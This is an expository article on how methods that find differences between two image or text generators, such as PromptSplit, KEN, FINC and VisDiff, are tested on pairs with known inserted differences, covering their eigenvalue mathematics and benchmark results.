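# Testing methods that find differences between image or text generators on pairs whose differences are known

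## The task of finding where two generators differ

A generator is a model that produces an image or a text in response to a prompt, such as Stable Diffusion or the language model behind a chatbot. People who build, buy or audit generators often want to know how two of them differ, but a handful of outputs is seldom enough to tell. For example, two image models can both draw competent pictures but depict "futuristic" or "cute" quite differently. Comparing thousands of outputs by eye is slow, so researchers have built difference-finding methods, which take outputs from two generators and report how the outputs differ and on which prompts.

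Such a method is hard to test on two real generators because nobody has a complete list of their differences to check its report against. Testers usually make a pair of generators, or a stand-in for a pair, introduce a known difference between them, and see whether the method finds it.

### What counts as a difference

An image generator given the prompt "an opera singer in a rage" ten times will normally return ten different pictures. A generator is therefore best treated as a conditional distribution, which gives each possible output x some probability for a given prompt t, written A(x | t) for generator A and B(x | t) for generator B. The two generators differ on a prompt when these distributions differ, and two unlike pictures are only weak evidence of that. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for the behaviour of a single model in *Reliable Behavior Discovery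 via False Discovery Rate Control*. One can predict outputs from inputs with a pattern of behaviour but not with a striking example, and many such examples may still not form a pattern.

A convenient example comes from Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*. Generator A adds flames to its images when the prompt mentions strong emotion, and generator B does not. (They found this in two real models: PixArt put fire behind opera singers where SDXL-Lightning did not.) A full statement of the difference has four parts:

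- what differs: flames in the image;
- on which prompts: those that mention strong emotion, which are the affected prompts;
- how often: the share of affected prompts on which A's images show flames and B's do not;
- in which generator: A.

A description of a difference needs to include both the kind of prompt on which the generators differ and how their outputs differ. Someone told only that "A adds flames" will wrongly expect fire behind a bowl of fruit. Knowing only that A and B disagree about angry singers isn't enough either, because the reader still doesn't know what A will draw.

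The second and third parts depend on each other. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts mention strong emotion, and A puts flames in its images for 30 of those 50 and for no other prompts, while B never does. The gap is 60 percentage points on those 50 prompts but 3 over all 1,000. A method that pools each generator's images and compares the two pools has to detect a feature present in 3% of A's images, and even if it succeeds, it cannot identify which prompts are affected.

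Most methods look for differences over groups of similar prompts, since a difference on one exact wording is of little use. For text generators, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, sort prompts into clusters by topic or intent and define a model's behaviour on a cluster as the plain average of its response distributions over the prompts in it. The choice of prompts limits which differences can be found. When they compared Llama 2 7B with a version that others had trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 candidate differences they drew from personality-style prompts survived their statistical check. On a second set of prompts, where the model continues sentences about people and other entities, about 10 of 50 survived. Similarly, no method can find the flames if no prompt in the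 collection mentions strong emotion.

### Why a quality score does not answer the question

The standard way to compare image generators is to give each a score. The best-known score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares embeddings of images. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a text, with similar items getting similar lists. FID uses a recognition network called Inception to embed the generator's images and a reference set of real images, then measures how far apart the two sets of embeddings are.

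The prompt does not come into it. This is easiest to see in a close relative of FID, the Kernel Inception Distance, whose formula in *Be More Diverse than the Most Diverse* (2024) builds on a distance with three terms:

E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

Here X and X′ are embeddings of two images from the generator, Y and Y′ are embeddings of two images from the reference set, and k measures how similar two embeddings are. The first two terms give the average similarity within each set, and the third subtracts the similarity between the sets. Randomly reassigning all of A's images to prompts would not change the score.

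CLIPScore does take the prompt into account, but it measures only how well an image matches the prompt, so it can miss details that one generator adds. For example, an image of an enraged soprano in front of a fire matches the prompt "an enraged soprano" perfectly well. *PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) gives a simpler example, in which one generator draws a woman whenever the prompt contains the word "person" and another always draws a man. Neither image is worse than the other, so a measure of quality need not distinguish them.

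One could in principle score how much the generators differ on each prompt, but estimating the two distributions takes many outputs from each generator for every prompt. Lotfian and colleagues consider this unnecessary when the aim is only to find the categories of prompt that matter. The scores would also only rank prompts by how much the generators differ, without showing that the difference involves flames.

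Benchmarks that break down their totals are better at showing where two generators differ. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026), the two leading models, Gemini 3 Pro Image and FLUX.2, have nearly equal totals, but FLUX.2 breaks the laws of physics more often and Gemini 3 Pro Image makes more errors labeled "hallucinated observation". However, someone has to list the error types in advance. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) criticize fixed evaluations in general for detecting only what their designers meant to measure. Pope and colleagues found a difference that no benchmark designer would have thought to test for. They edited a Llama 3 model's weights to change ten facts. A yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change, but in longer answers the edited model kept bringing up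 Belarus, Albania and the USSR, apparently because some of the edited facts concerned those places.

### Two kinds of method

The methods under test fall roughly into two families, and they return rather different things.

PromptSplit, from Lotfian and colleagues, is one of the methods that compare embeddings. It embeds each prompt and each output and joins the two into one representation, so that two prompt-output pairs are close only if both their prompts and their outputs are alike. It then looks for directions in this joint space in which one generator's pairs concentrate more than the other's. Each such direction gives a mode, which is a group of similar prompt-output pairs, and an eigenvalue that measures the mode's size. In the running example, one mode would ideally be full of furious singers and weeping widows with orange backgrounds, and the user would have to look at the group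 and supply the word "flames". The groups can be easy to interpret on real language models. When Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 were given 20,000 trivia questions, one of the leading modes contained questions about who played or voiced a character, and in the four examples shown Qwen 3 answered Morgan Freeman every time. Lotfian and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis reflects only what the chosen embeddings capture. If the embeddings give a burning stage and a red curtain nearly the same numbers, the method can't separate the two.

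The other family uses language models to write descriptions of the difference and then checks them against the data. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3 reads samples from two collections of text and proposes hypotheses about how they differ, and a second model judges how often each hypothesis holds in each collection. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces VisDiff, which applies this approach to images. One model captions 20 images from each set, GPT-4 reads the captions and proposes differences, and CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space, ranks each proposal by how well it separates the full sets. CompCon, by Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues, also searches for a description of the prompts on which the difference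 appears, which VisDiff does not do. An example of its output is "flames, on prompts about strong emotion". *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares text generators. GPT-4o proposes axes such as "formal to friendly", and two other language models judge which of two answers to the same prompt lies further along each axis. The average of these judgments measures how consistently the generators differ on that axis.

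The check is needed because the first model, given a few dozen outputs, will nearly always report some difference, which may well be an accident of the sample. Answers from this family are easy to read, but one answer can combine several differences. Pope and colleagues remark that their sentences tend to bundle correlated ones, because a longer description makes it easier to guess which model wrote a text.

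At least one approach falls between the two families. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into tens of thousands of features. These features form an embedding in which most of the numbers have a short label, such as "mentions of dogs". To compare two collections of texts, the method counts how many texts in each collection activate each feature and finds the features whose counts differ most.

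### Why a test needs a known answer

A reported difference can be checked without a full list of the true differences. If a method reports that generator A adds flames on prompts about strong emotion, one can write new prompts about strong emotion, run both generators on them and count how often flames appear. Zhong and colleagues relied on this when they assembled 675 open problems. They had no reference solutions, but they could still evaluate any discovery a system produced.

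Madras and colleagues tested several existing methods in which one language model investigates another and decides by its own judgement what it has found. They tried to replicate each reported behaviour with 100 new queries and estimated false discovery rates, the expected share of reported behaviours that are not real, of between about 0.4 and 0.95. These figures are for behaviours of single models and may not carry over exactly to comparisons of two, but there is no obvious reason to expect unaided judgement to be more reliable there.

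Such a check cannot count the differences that a method missed. A method that reports one true difference and misses forty would show no errors. Calculating the fraction it found requires the total number of differences, which is not available for two real generators. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their own evaluation, which scores reported differences on held-out prompts, "cannot assess if true differences go undetected". Madras and colleagues describe the same problem for statistical power, which is normally the probability that a test detects a real effect. They call power ill-defined for behaviour discovery because the true effects usually cannot be listed or sampled. They count true discoveries instead, which allows them to rank methods on the same model but not to say how close any method came to finding everything.

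More work would not produce a complete count of the differences between two generators, because there is no end to the possible prompts and the same difference can be described in several ways. When Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one method reported that the newer release used more tables, and another reported that it used more pipe and hyphen characters, which are used to type tables. Some people would count these as one difference and others as two.

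A list of differences compiled by people is a partial substitute. To test VibeCheck, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues used a study in which 200 annotators had described how ChatGPT's answers differ from human ones. VibeCheck found most of the annotators' points but missed two, including that ChatGPT may invent facts. This comparison reveals some of VibeCheck's omissions, but it can't reveal what the annotators overlooked.

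Testers therefore put a difference into a pair on purpose, which is called an inserted difference. The recorded description of it is the known answer, or ground truth in most papers. Recovery means that the method's report matches the known answer. Kempf and colleagues ran two methods on a model that others had fine-tuned (trained further) to silently assume that its user is a woman. Both methods correctly reported that the model's answers were shorter and poorer, but neither mentioned the assumption. If nobody had known the purpose of the fine-tuning, these reports would have looked successful.

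A method should recover the known differences without reporting differences where the generators are alike. Lotfian and colleagues combine these requirements when they ask whether PromptSplit can "capture the disagreement and ignore the similarities". A false alarm is a reported difference that does not exist. Chance can easily produce one, since even a single generator run twice on the same prompts gives two different sets of pictures. The two requirements conflict, because a method can recover every inserted difference by reporting everything and avoid every false alarm by reporting nothing. When Madras and colleagues added a statistical filter after the language-model investigators, false discoveries fell to about the 10% they were aiming for, but the number of true discoveries also fell, by 36% on average for the same number of queries.

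To build pairs with known differences, testers have drawn artificial data points from chosen distributions, sorted labelled images or texts into two sets, run one image generator on two versions of each prompt, run one language model under two sets of instructions, and fine-tuned a model to add a behaviour that the original lacks. Roughly in that order, the pairs become more like real generators and testers have less control over them. Testers choose every difference between sets of artificial points, but fine-tuning also causes changes they didn't intend, so a method can correctly report a difference that the known answer leaves out.

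## Artificial data points with a chosen number of differences

The simplest kind of test pair involves no generators. Lotfian and colleagues drew random points to represent the embeddings of prompts and outputs, made some groups of points differ between the two sides of the pair, and checked whether PromptSplit found as many differences as they had put in. PromptSplit's arithmetic determines how many differences it should find and how large they should appear.

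### From pairs to eigenvalues

PromptSplit takes two lists of prompt-output pairs, one from each generator, and embeds every prompt and output as a vector. Lotfian and colleagues used Sentence-BERT for text and DINOv2 for images.

A function known as a kernel then measures how similar two vectors are. Their experiments use the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two vectors, and σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical vectors have similarity 1, vectors a distance σ apart have about 0.61, and vectors 3σ apart have about 0.01. Any such kernel equals the inner product of two other vectors, φ(x) and φ(x′), which usually have many more entries. The inner product is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The remaining steps use these feature vectors.

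Next, PromptSplit joins each prompt to its output by taking the tensor product of their vectors, which multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. For example, a prompt (1, 0) and an output (0, 1) give (0, 1, 0, 0). The similarity of two pairs is the similarity of their prompts times the similarity of their outputs. Putting the two vectors end to end would add the similarities instead, so two pairs with the same output but unrelated prompts would still count as half alike. *SPARKE* (2025), a method for making an image generator's pictures more varied, also multiplies prompt and output similarities.

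Each generator now has a collection of joint vectors, which PromptSplit summarizes in a covariance matrix. It multiplies each joint vector by itself, giving a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the vector's i-th and j-th numbers, and averages these tables over the n pairs:

C = (1/n) Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ

Statisticians usually subtract the average vector before computing the matrix, but PromptSplit does not. The matrix records how much of the data lies along each direction in the joint space. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. If the pairs fall into tight groups that have nothing in common, each group has its own eigenvector, and the eigenvalue is the group's share of the pairs, so a group of 200 among 1,000 pairs has an eigenvalue of 0.2. The eigenvalues of one generator's matrix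 add up to 1.

The comparison itself is a subtraction:

Λ = C_A − η C_B

With the weight η set to 1, a group that makes up 20% of A's pairs and 5% of B's has an eigenvalue of 0.15, and a group equally common in both has an eigenvalue of 0. Positive eigenvalues therefore correspond to groups that are more common in A, and negative ones to groups that are more common in B. With a larger η, a group must be more than η times as common in A as in B to have a positive eigenvalue. At η = 5, the 20% group would no longer have one, since 0.20 is less than 5 × 0.05.

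The mode for each large positive eigenvalue consists of the pairs most closely aligned with its eigenvector. Pairs belong to it to varying degrees, so Lotfian and colleagues call the modes "soft modes of discrepancy".

The subtraction compares how often each prompt-output pair occurs, so it reveals a difference in behaviour only if both generators received the same mix of prompts. If 60% of A's prompts are about cats and only 50% of B's are, the cat pairs would show an eigenvalue of about 0.1 even if the two generators behave identically.

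### Two prompts and two answers

A small example shows what the prompt adds. Two text generators receive the prompts "cat" and "dog" equally often and answer with a colour. Generator A always answers "black" to "cat" and "white" to "dog", and generator B does the reverse. Each word gets a one-hot vector, which has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. "Cat" and "black" are (1, 0), and "dog" and "white" are (0, 1).

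Half of the answers from both A and B are "black" and half are "white". Without the prompts, both covariance matrices have 1/2 in each diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere, so their difference is zero. A method that uses only the answers therefore can't distinguish A from B, however much data it has.

The tensor product gives each of the four possible pairs its own coordinate. Both covariance matrices are again diagonal, and the eigenvalues of their difference are the differences between the shares.

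| Pair | Share of A's pairs | Share of B's pairs | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, black | 1/2 | 0 | +1/2 |
| cat, white | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| dog, black | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| dog, white | 1/2 | 0 | +1/2 |

The two positive eigenvalues are A's two habits and the two negative ones are B's.

The cancellation is complete only because the prompts can't be inferred from the answers. If A and B were image generators, A would draw black cats and white dogs while B would draw white cats and black dogs, and a good embedding would separate these four kinds of picture without any prompt. The prompt matters most when outputs are short or generic, or when the same output is right for one prompt and odd for another.

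The positive half of the table presents another problem, because eigenvectors are not unique when their eigenvalues are equal. Any blend of the two directions is also an eigenvector, so a program could correctly return two eigenvalues of 1/2 and still present a mode that mixes "cat, black" with "dog, white".

### Earlier methods that left the prompt out

PromptSplit took the subtraction from Kernel-based Entropic Novelty (KEN), a method that uses only outputs. Zhang, Li and Farnia (2024) introduced KEN in *An Interpretable Evaluation of Entropy-based Novelty of Generative Models*. They proved that if the outputs form narrow, well-separated groups, the positive eigenvalues approximate a − ηb for every group where that number is positive. Here a and b are the group's shares in the two sets, and η is a weight. The approximation gets worse as the groups widen relative to the bandwidth or move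 closer together. The researchers also set η to 10 to find types of portrait that one image model hardly ever produced, such as people with a microphone.

KEN condenses the positive eigenvalues λᵢ, whose sum is S, into one score:

KEN = Σ λᵢ log(S / λᵢ)

The score rises with the total share of new outputs and with the number of groups they fall into.

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on Gaussian mixtures, which combine several clouds of random points, each spread around its own centre. Their reference set had four clouds in a plane, centred one unit above, below, left and right of the origin, and they placed new clouds in the gaps between these. Adding two more new clouds to the test set raised the score from 0.74 to 1.40, and two more eigenvalues stood out. These scores are close to log 2 ≈ 0.69 and log 4 ≈ 1.39, which the formula gives for two and four equally common groups that are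 entirely new.

In a harder version, the test set had six equally common clouds, two of which sat exactly on clouds of the reference set. Each of these two made up 1/6 of the test set and 1/4 of the reference set, so they should not count as new. Only four eigenvalues stood out, and the score was 0.92, which matches the formula's value for four new groups of 1/6 each. When the shared clouds became more common in the test set than in the reference set, they also produced eigenvalues that stood out, close to the difference in frequency. For two identical distributions, the score was nearly 0.

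The same tests show that KEN's score measures only what appears more often in the other set than in the reference set. Adding four clouds to the reference set hardly changed the score (from 1.40 to 1.39), but it raised the score with the two sets swapped from 1.40 to 1.83. To find what appears more often in the reference set, the user has to swap the sets or look at the negative eigenvalues.

KEN is slow on large collections. *Unveiling Differences in Generative Models* (Zhang, Jalali and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with FINC (Fourier-based Identification of Novel Clusters), which approximates the same comparison. With 50,000 ImageNet images per set, KEN had not finished on a CPU after 24 hours, while FINC took about ten minutes.

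FINC's own test with a known answer uses pictures of handwritten digits instead of random points. The testers split MNIST in half and kept one half grey as the reference. In the other half, they coloured every second image, using a different colour for each digit. FINC's top ten modes were the ten kinds of coloured digit. This is a fairly easy case because FINC compared raw pixels, and colouring a digit changes many pixel values at once. The grey digits in the two halves are different images, so FINC also had to ignore ordinary variation in handwriting.

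Neither KEN nor FINC would report anything in the cat-and-dog example.

### The Gaussian-mixture test

PromptSplit's test adds prompts to this design. Lotfian and colleagues simulated 800 output embeddings for each generator by drawing 100 points from each of eight Gaussian components in 50 dimensions. The 100 points from a component share one prompt, a one-hot vector of length eight, as if each generator had answered eight unrelated prompts 100 times each. The researchers then made k of the eight components differ between the two generators and kept the others alike.

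PromptSplit returned k large positive eigenvalues and k large negative ones. When all eight components coincided, every eigenvalue was close to zero and differed from it only by chance.

The theory predicts this result. Each component makes up one eighth of its side. If one of them moves, A and B each have a group with a share of 1/8 that the other lacks, so ideally the eigenvalues are +0.125 and −0.125. One inserted difference thus produces two large eigenvalues, and counting both signs would count it twice.

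With groups this distinct, the count follows from the algebra, so a failure would have pointed to a mistake in the derivation or the code. Success rules out such mistakes, but it is weak evidence about how the method performs under harder conditions. The prompts are one-hot vectors, so any two different prompts are equally similar, whereas real prompts overlap in topic and wording. The test also uses no embedding model, so it cannot show whether DINOv2 captures the kind of difference a user cares about.

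A correct count is also only modest evidence that the method works. All eight components have the same share, so their eigenvalues are nearly equal, and eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues can blend. A program could return exactly k positive eigenvalues with modes that mix several components. Components of clearly different sizes would better test whether each mode contains the right pairs.

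The 50 dimensions make the test harder than KEN's version in the plane. Suppose each cloud has a standard deviation of one tenth of the bandwidth in every dimension. Two random points from the same cloud have an average similarity of (1 + 2 × 0.01)^(−d/2), where d is the number of dimensions. That is 0.98 in the plane but only 0.61 in 50 dimensions, because the small distances in each dimension add up. In 50 dimensions, a component with a share of 0.125 would have a main eigenvalue of about 0.076, and the rest of its weight would be spread over many small ones. For k eigenvalues to stand out, the bandwidth has to be large enough that points in the same cloud are similar, but small enough that points in different clouds are not.

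### How large an eigenvalue a difference produces

Real generators seldom differ as completely as data sets in which a whole cloud of points has moved. A generator may change only some of its answers, and the new answers may resemble the old ones. A short calculation, which is not in Lotfian and colleagues' paper, shows how both factors affect the eigenvalue in an idealised case.

Let w be the share of prompts affected. Assume that the embedding treats all of these as the same prompt, and as unrelated to every other prompt. On the affected prompts B always gives one output, with feature vector b. A gives the same output most of the time, but in a share p of cases it gives a new one, with feature vector a. Both vectors have length 1, and s is the similarity between the two outputs. The unaffected prompts cancel, and with η = 1 what remains is

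C_A − C_B = w [p aaᵀ + (1 − p) bbᵀ − bbᵀ] = wp (aaᵀ − bbᵀ)

The matrix aaᵀ − bbᵀ has at most two eigenvalues other than zero. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which here is 1 − 1 = 0, so the two must be +λ and −λ. The diagonal entries of the squared matrix add up to 2 − 2s², which must equal 2λ². Hence λ = √(1 − s²), and the difference appears with the eigenvalue

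w · p · √(1 − s²)

together with its negative counterpart.

In the Gaussian-mixture test, w is 1/8 and p is 1. If the old and new outputs have nothing in common (s = 0), the eigenvalue is 0.125, as before. Because of the square root, it falls slowly at first, and at a similarity of 0.5 it is still 87% of its full size. It drops to about 0.054 at a similarity of 0.9 and about 0.018 at 0.99, so the eigenvalue for a change that barely affects the embedding will approach the level of chance variation.

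The eigenvalue depends on the shares w and p only through their product. A generator that changes every answer on 1% of prompts gets the same eigenvalue as one that changes 10% of its answers on 10% of prompts. In the earlier example, 5% of prompts mentioned strong emotion and A added flames to 60% of the images for them, so the eigenvalue is at most 0.03, no larger than the 3-point gap between the pooled images. Including the prompt stops opposite differences from cancelling and shows the user which prompts are involved, but it does not make a rare difference any bigger.

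Even an eigenvalue of 0.03 requires the embedding to place all the emotional prompts together. If it treated the 50 prompts in that example as unrelated, the flames would appear as 30 separate eigenvalues of at most 0.001 each. A wider bandwidth for the prompts would gather the flames into one mode. A wider bandwidth for the outputs does harm, because it makes old and new outputs look more alike. Doubling it raises a similarity of 0.5 to 0.84 and cuts the eigenvalue by more than a third. Zhang and colleagues found that small bandwidths in FINC gave narrow modes with very similar images, while large ones gave broader, more varied modes. An eigenvalue therefore depends on the settings as well as the generators, so it makes little sense to compare eigenvalues from runs with different bandwidths or embeddings.

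The formula also helps interpret results from real generators. Lotfian and colleagues compared portraits of people in nine occupations by PixArt-Σ and SDXL, with 500 images per occupation. The largest eigenvalue, for nurses, was about 0.065. Each occupation accounts for one ninth of the prompts, so the eigenvalue can't exceed about 0.11. Under the idealised assumptions, 0.065 could mean that 59% of PixArt-Σ's nurses are completely unlike SDXL's, or that all of them differ moderately, with a similarity of about 0.81. The eigenvalue is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the pictures.

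### Approximating the eigenvalues for larger samples

The Gaussian-mixture test is small enough for exact computation, but real comparisons often are not. The tensor product of two 512-number embeddings has 262,144 numbers, so even with a plain inner product as the kernel, the covariance matrix would have 262,144 rows. Instead of building that matrix, PromptSplit builds a table of the similarities between all the prompt-output pairs, scaled by the sample sizes and with a minus sign on the rows that belong to B. This table has the same non-zero eigenvalues as Λ, and its size depends only on the number of pairs, which gives 1,600 rows in the mixture test.

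The time to find the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the number of pairs. Lotfian and colleagues found that the exact method took 112 seconds for 5,000 pairs per generator and 903 seconds, about eight times as long, for 10,000.

For larger samples, the method uses random features, as FINC does. For each feature, it draws one random frequency vector for the prompt embedding and another for the output embedding, takes the inner product of each embedding with its frequency vector, adds the two, and records the cosine and sine of the sum. A single feature gives a very rough estimate of the similarity between two pairs, but the estimate's expected value is exactly the product of the prompt similarity and the output similarity. Averaging over r features makes the estimate more accurate. The size of the matrix to be analysed then depends on r rather than on the number of pairs. With r = 1,000,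 the method handled 30,000 pairs per generator in 18 seconds.

Lotfian and colleagues' theorem puts the error at order 1/√r. With probability at least 1 − δ, the full list of approximate eigenvalues lies within

√((8 + 8η²)/r) · (1 + √(2 log(1/δ)))

of the exact list. (An early abstract of the paper gives 1/r², which neither the theorem nor its proof supports.) Halving the error therefore takes four times as many features. The proof also treats the table of similarities as symmetric, which the minus signs prevent. For the corresponding table without prompts, Zhang and colleagues allowed for the asymmetry and proved a weaker guarantee for FINC, in which the error shrinks only with the fourth root of r.

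Even the stronger bound guarantees little accuracy at the usual settings. With η = 1, r = 3,000 and 95% confidence, it is about 0.25, twice the eigenvalue of a fully changed component in the mixture test. Reducing it to 0.125 would take about 12,000 features. These bounds cover the worst case, and the actual error seems to be much smaller. On 30,000 pairs each from SDXL and PixArt-Σ, 800 features recovered the main modes, but the eigenvalues were too small and the minor modes were noisier. The order of the modes became stable between 1,500 and 2,000 features, and the top modes at 3,000 were almost the same as at 5,000. Lotfian and colleagues chose 3,000. They also used the approximate version for their test on images of digits, because there were too many images for the exact version.

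## Labelled images and texts sorted into two sets

Testers can sort real, already labelled images or texts into two sets that stand in for the outputs of two generators. If one set holds photographs of dogs and the other photographs of cats, the known difference is the animal. This shows whether a method can detect the things people see in a picture or a text, which a test on random points can't show. Testers don't have to run a generator, and the sets have the natural variety of real images and texts.

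### Grey and coloured digits

Lotfian and colleagues built a pair with known differences from two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST, which is grey, and MNIST-M, which has coloured backgrounds. They used 20 prompts, one for each digit in grey and one for each in colour, and took 1,000 images per prompt as the answers. On the test side, they used grey digits for the colour prompts for digits 5 to 9. On the reference side, they used coloured digits for the grey prompts for digits 0 to 4. All other images matched their prompts, so the two sides differed on ten of the 20 prompts.

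PromptSplit's top ten modes were the ten mismatched prompts. This is better evidence than the Gaussian-mixture test because it involves real embedding models. DINOv2 had to place 1,000 differently written threes close together, and Sentence-BERT had to separate the prompts for a grey three and a coloured three. The differences were also fairly small. Each prompt accounts for one twentieth of the pairs, so no eigenvalue could be much above 0.05. The approximate version found the differences even though its worst-case error is about 0.25, five times that size.

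Lotfian and colleagues report the result in one sentence and a figure, without an error rate. They don't say how many of the pairs in each mode belonged to the right prompt. They also didn't try a weaker difference, such as the wrong colour in only a tenth of the images.

The design has another limitation: methods that ignore prompts, such as KEN, should also detect the differences. On the test side, 15 of the 20 prompts got grey digits, compared with 5 on the reference side. Half of the threes are grey on the test side and none are on the reference side. All of the sevens are grey on the test side, compared with half on the reference side. Each of the ten digits is more common in grey on the test side, by one twentieth of all images, so a method that ignores prompts should return ten modes of about the same size. It could not show whether the extra grey sevens came from the grey prompt or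 the colour prompt.

In a stricter version, the test side would follow every prompt and the reference side would swap grey and colour for every digit. The pooled images would then be alike on both sides, as in the cat-and-dog example, so only a method that uses the prompts could find the difference.

### VisDiffBench

PromptSplit returns a group of pairs, which testers can compare with a list of prompts. Because VisDiff returns a sentence, testing it requires a known answer in words. Dunlap and colleagues built VisDiffBench for this purpose. It contains 187 pairs of image sets, with a written description of the difference for each pair.

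| Source | Pairs | Images per set | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 14 | 500 | cartoons vs. ordinary images of the same kinds of object |
| ImageNet* | 23 | 500 | objects at dusk vs. ordinary images of objects |
| Web search, easy | 50 | 100 | dogs playing in a park vs. cats playing in a park |
| Web search, medium | 50 | 100 | SUVs on a road vs. sedans on a road |
| Web search, hard | 50 | 100 | people practising yoga in the mountains vs. people meditating there |

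The first two sources are existing collections based on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. For the web-search pairs, Dunlap and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 50 pairs of sentences at each level of difficulty and corrected the levels by hand. They downloaded the top 100 Bing images for each sentence, so each image's label is the sentence used to search for it.

VisDiff runs three rounds, in each of which it captions new random samples of images with the image model BLIP-2 and makes ten proposals. It then uses CLIP to score how well each image matches each proposal, and ranks the proposals by the probability that a random image from the first set scores higher than a random image from the second. A probability of 0.5 means the proposal does not separate the sets at all, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. VisDiff drops proposals for which the two sets' scores do not differ significantly.

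An LLM judge, again GPT-4, gives each remaining description 1 for a match with the known answer, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. Top-1 accuracy is the average score of the first-ranked description, and top-5 accuracy is the average of the best score among the first five. Because partial matches count for half, a top-1 accuracy of 0.61 could mean that VisDiff was fully right on 61% of the pairs, or that it was fully right on 50% and partly right on another 22%.

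The table gives top-1 and top-5 accuracy for VisDiff and for two other ways of producing the proposals, with the same ranking by CLIP.

| Pairs | Captions read by GPT-4 (VisDiff) | Grid of 40 images shown to GPT-4V | Difference between average embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.48 / 0.69 |
| Medium | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.75 / 0.87 | 0.13 / 0.33 |
| Hard | 0.61 / 0.80 | 0.57 / 0.74 | 0.12 / 0.23 |
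| ImageNet-R and ImageNet* | 0.78 / 0.96 | 0.86 / 0.92 | 0.68 / 0.85 |

GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, did better on the easy pairs and worse on the hard ones, perhaps because a grid of 40 small pictures loses detail. The last method subtracts one set's average embedding from the other's and uses BLIP-2 to put the result into words. It did fairly well on the ImageNet pairs, most of which differ in style. Dunlap and colleagues explain that subtracting "an image" from "clipart of an image" leaves "clipart", while "cat" minus "dog" has no clear meaning.

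The ranking matters too. On the hard pairs, removing it lowered top-1 accuracy from 0.61 to 0.54 and top-5 accuracy from 0.80 to 0.68.

In all these pairs, the difference is as large as it can be, since in principle every image in the first set has the property and none in the second does. Two generators seldom differ so cleanly, so Dunlap and colleagues swapped some images between the two sets in each hard pair. With 30% swapped, the property appears in 70% of one set and 30% of the other, and top-1 accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.49. The loss is modest, but this gap of 40 percentage points is still far larger than the 3 points in the example of the flames. With half of the images swapped, the sets had the same mix and accuracy was close to zero. That result is little evidence about false alarms, because a wrong answer and no answer both score zero.

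The benchmark also covers only some kinds of difference. Dunlap and colleagues note that most concern objects, styles and actions, and that none concern position, size or image quality. Two competent generators given the prompt "dogs playing in a park" will both produce images of dogs, so a set of dog images paired with a set of cat images is a poor substitute for the output of two generators. When Dunlap and colleagues ran VisDiff on two versions of Stable Diffusion, the top differences included more vibrant colours and more pictures with frames or borders. The style pairs from ImageNet-R and ImageNet* are closer to these differences, but there are only 37 of them.

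### How VisDiff has fared since

Riccio, Galati and colleagues (2025), in *ImageSet2Text*, tried to improve VisDiff by replacing its captions with descriptions from a new system. The system asks questions about ten random images at a time, proposes features that the set has in common, and keeps those that CLIP confirms on at least 80% of the images. On the 150 web-search pairs, the new descriptions raised VisDiff's top-1 accuracy from 0.61 to 0.66 on the hard pairs and by 0.02 on the easy and medium ones. With 50 pairs per level, a gain of 0.05 amounts to two and a half full marks, so richer descriptions seem to help only a little.

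VisDiff did much worse on medical images. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 57 pairs of chest X-ray sets, such as patients with and without a particular tube. They used GPT-4o to generate 150 candidate differences, and radiologists kept the useful ones. A radiologist's written report served as the label for each X-ray. VisDiff's top-1 accuracy was 0.0175, or one full mark in 57 pairs. Shen and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, so the original version might have done somewhat better.

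VisDiff sometimes proposed the right difference but ranked it too low. Its accuracy was 0.29 when a correct proposal at any rank counted. With captions from a model trained on chest X-rays, this figure rose to 0.78, but top-1 accuracy reached only 0.10. Replacing CLIP with a version trained on X-rays raised top-1 accuracy to 0.29. The full RadDiff system also shows the images to the language model and refines its proposals over several rounds. It reached 0.47, and 0.23 on the hardest pairs.

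VisDiff's good results on web photographs thus depended on BLIP-2 and CLIP, which work well on such photographs. Anyone comparing two generators of X-rays or other unusual images would need a test with that kind of image.

### Film genres and tones of voice

Jiang and colleagues used the same construction with text to test their method. The method is based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into labelled features.

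The method passes every text through the same "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, whether or not that model wrote the text. The autoencoder then shows which of about 65,000 features are active somewhere in the text. A language model labelled the features by comparing phrases that activate each one with phrases that do not. The method outputs a list of the features whose frequencies differ most between the two sets.

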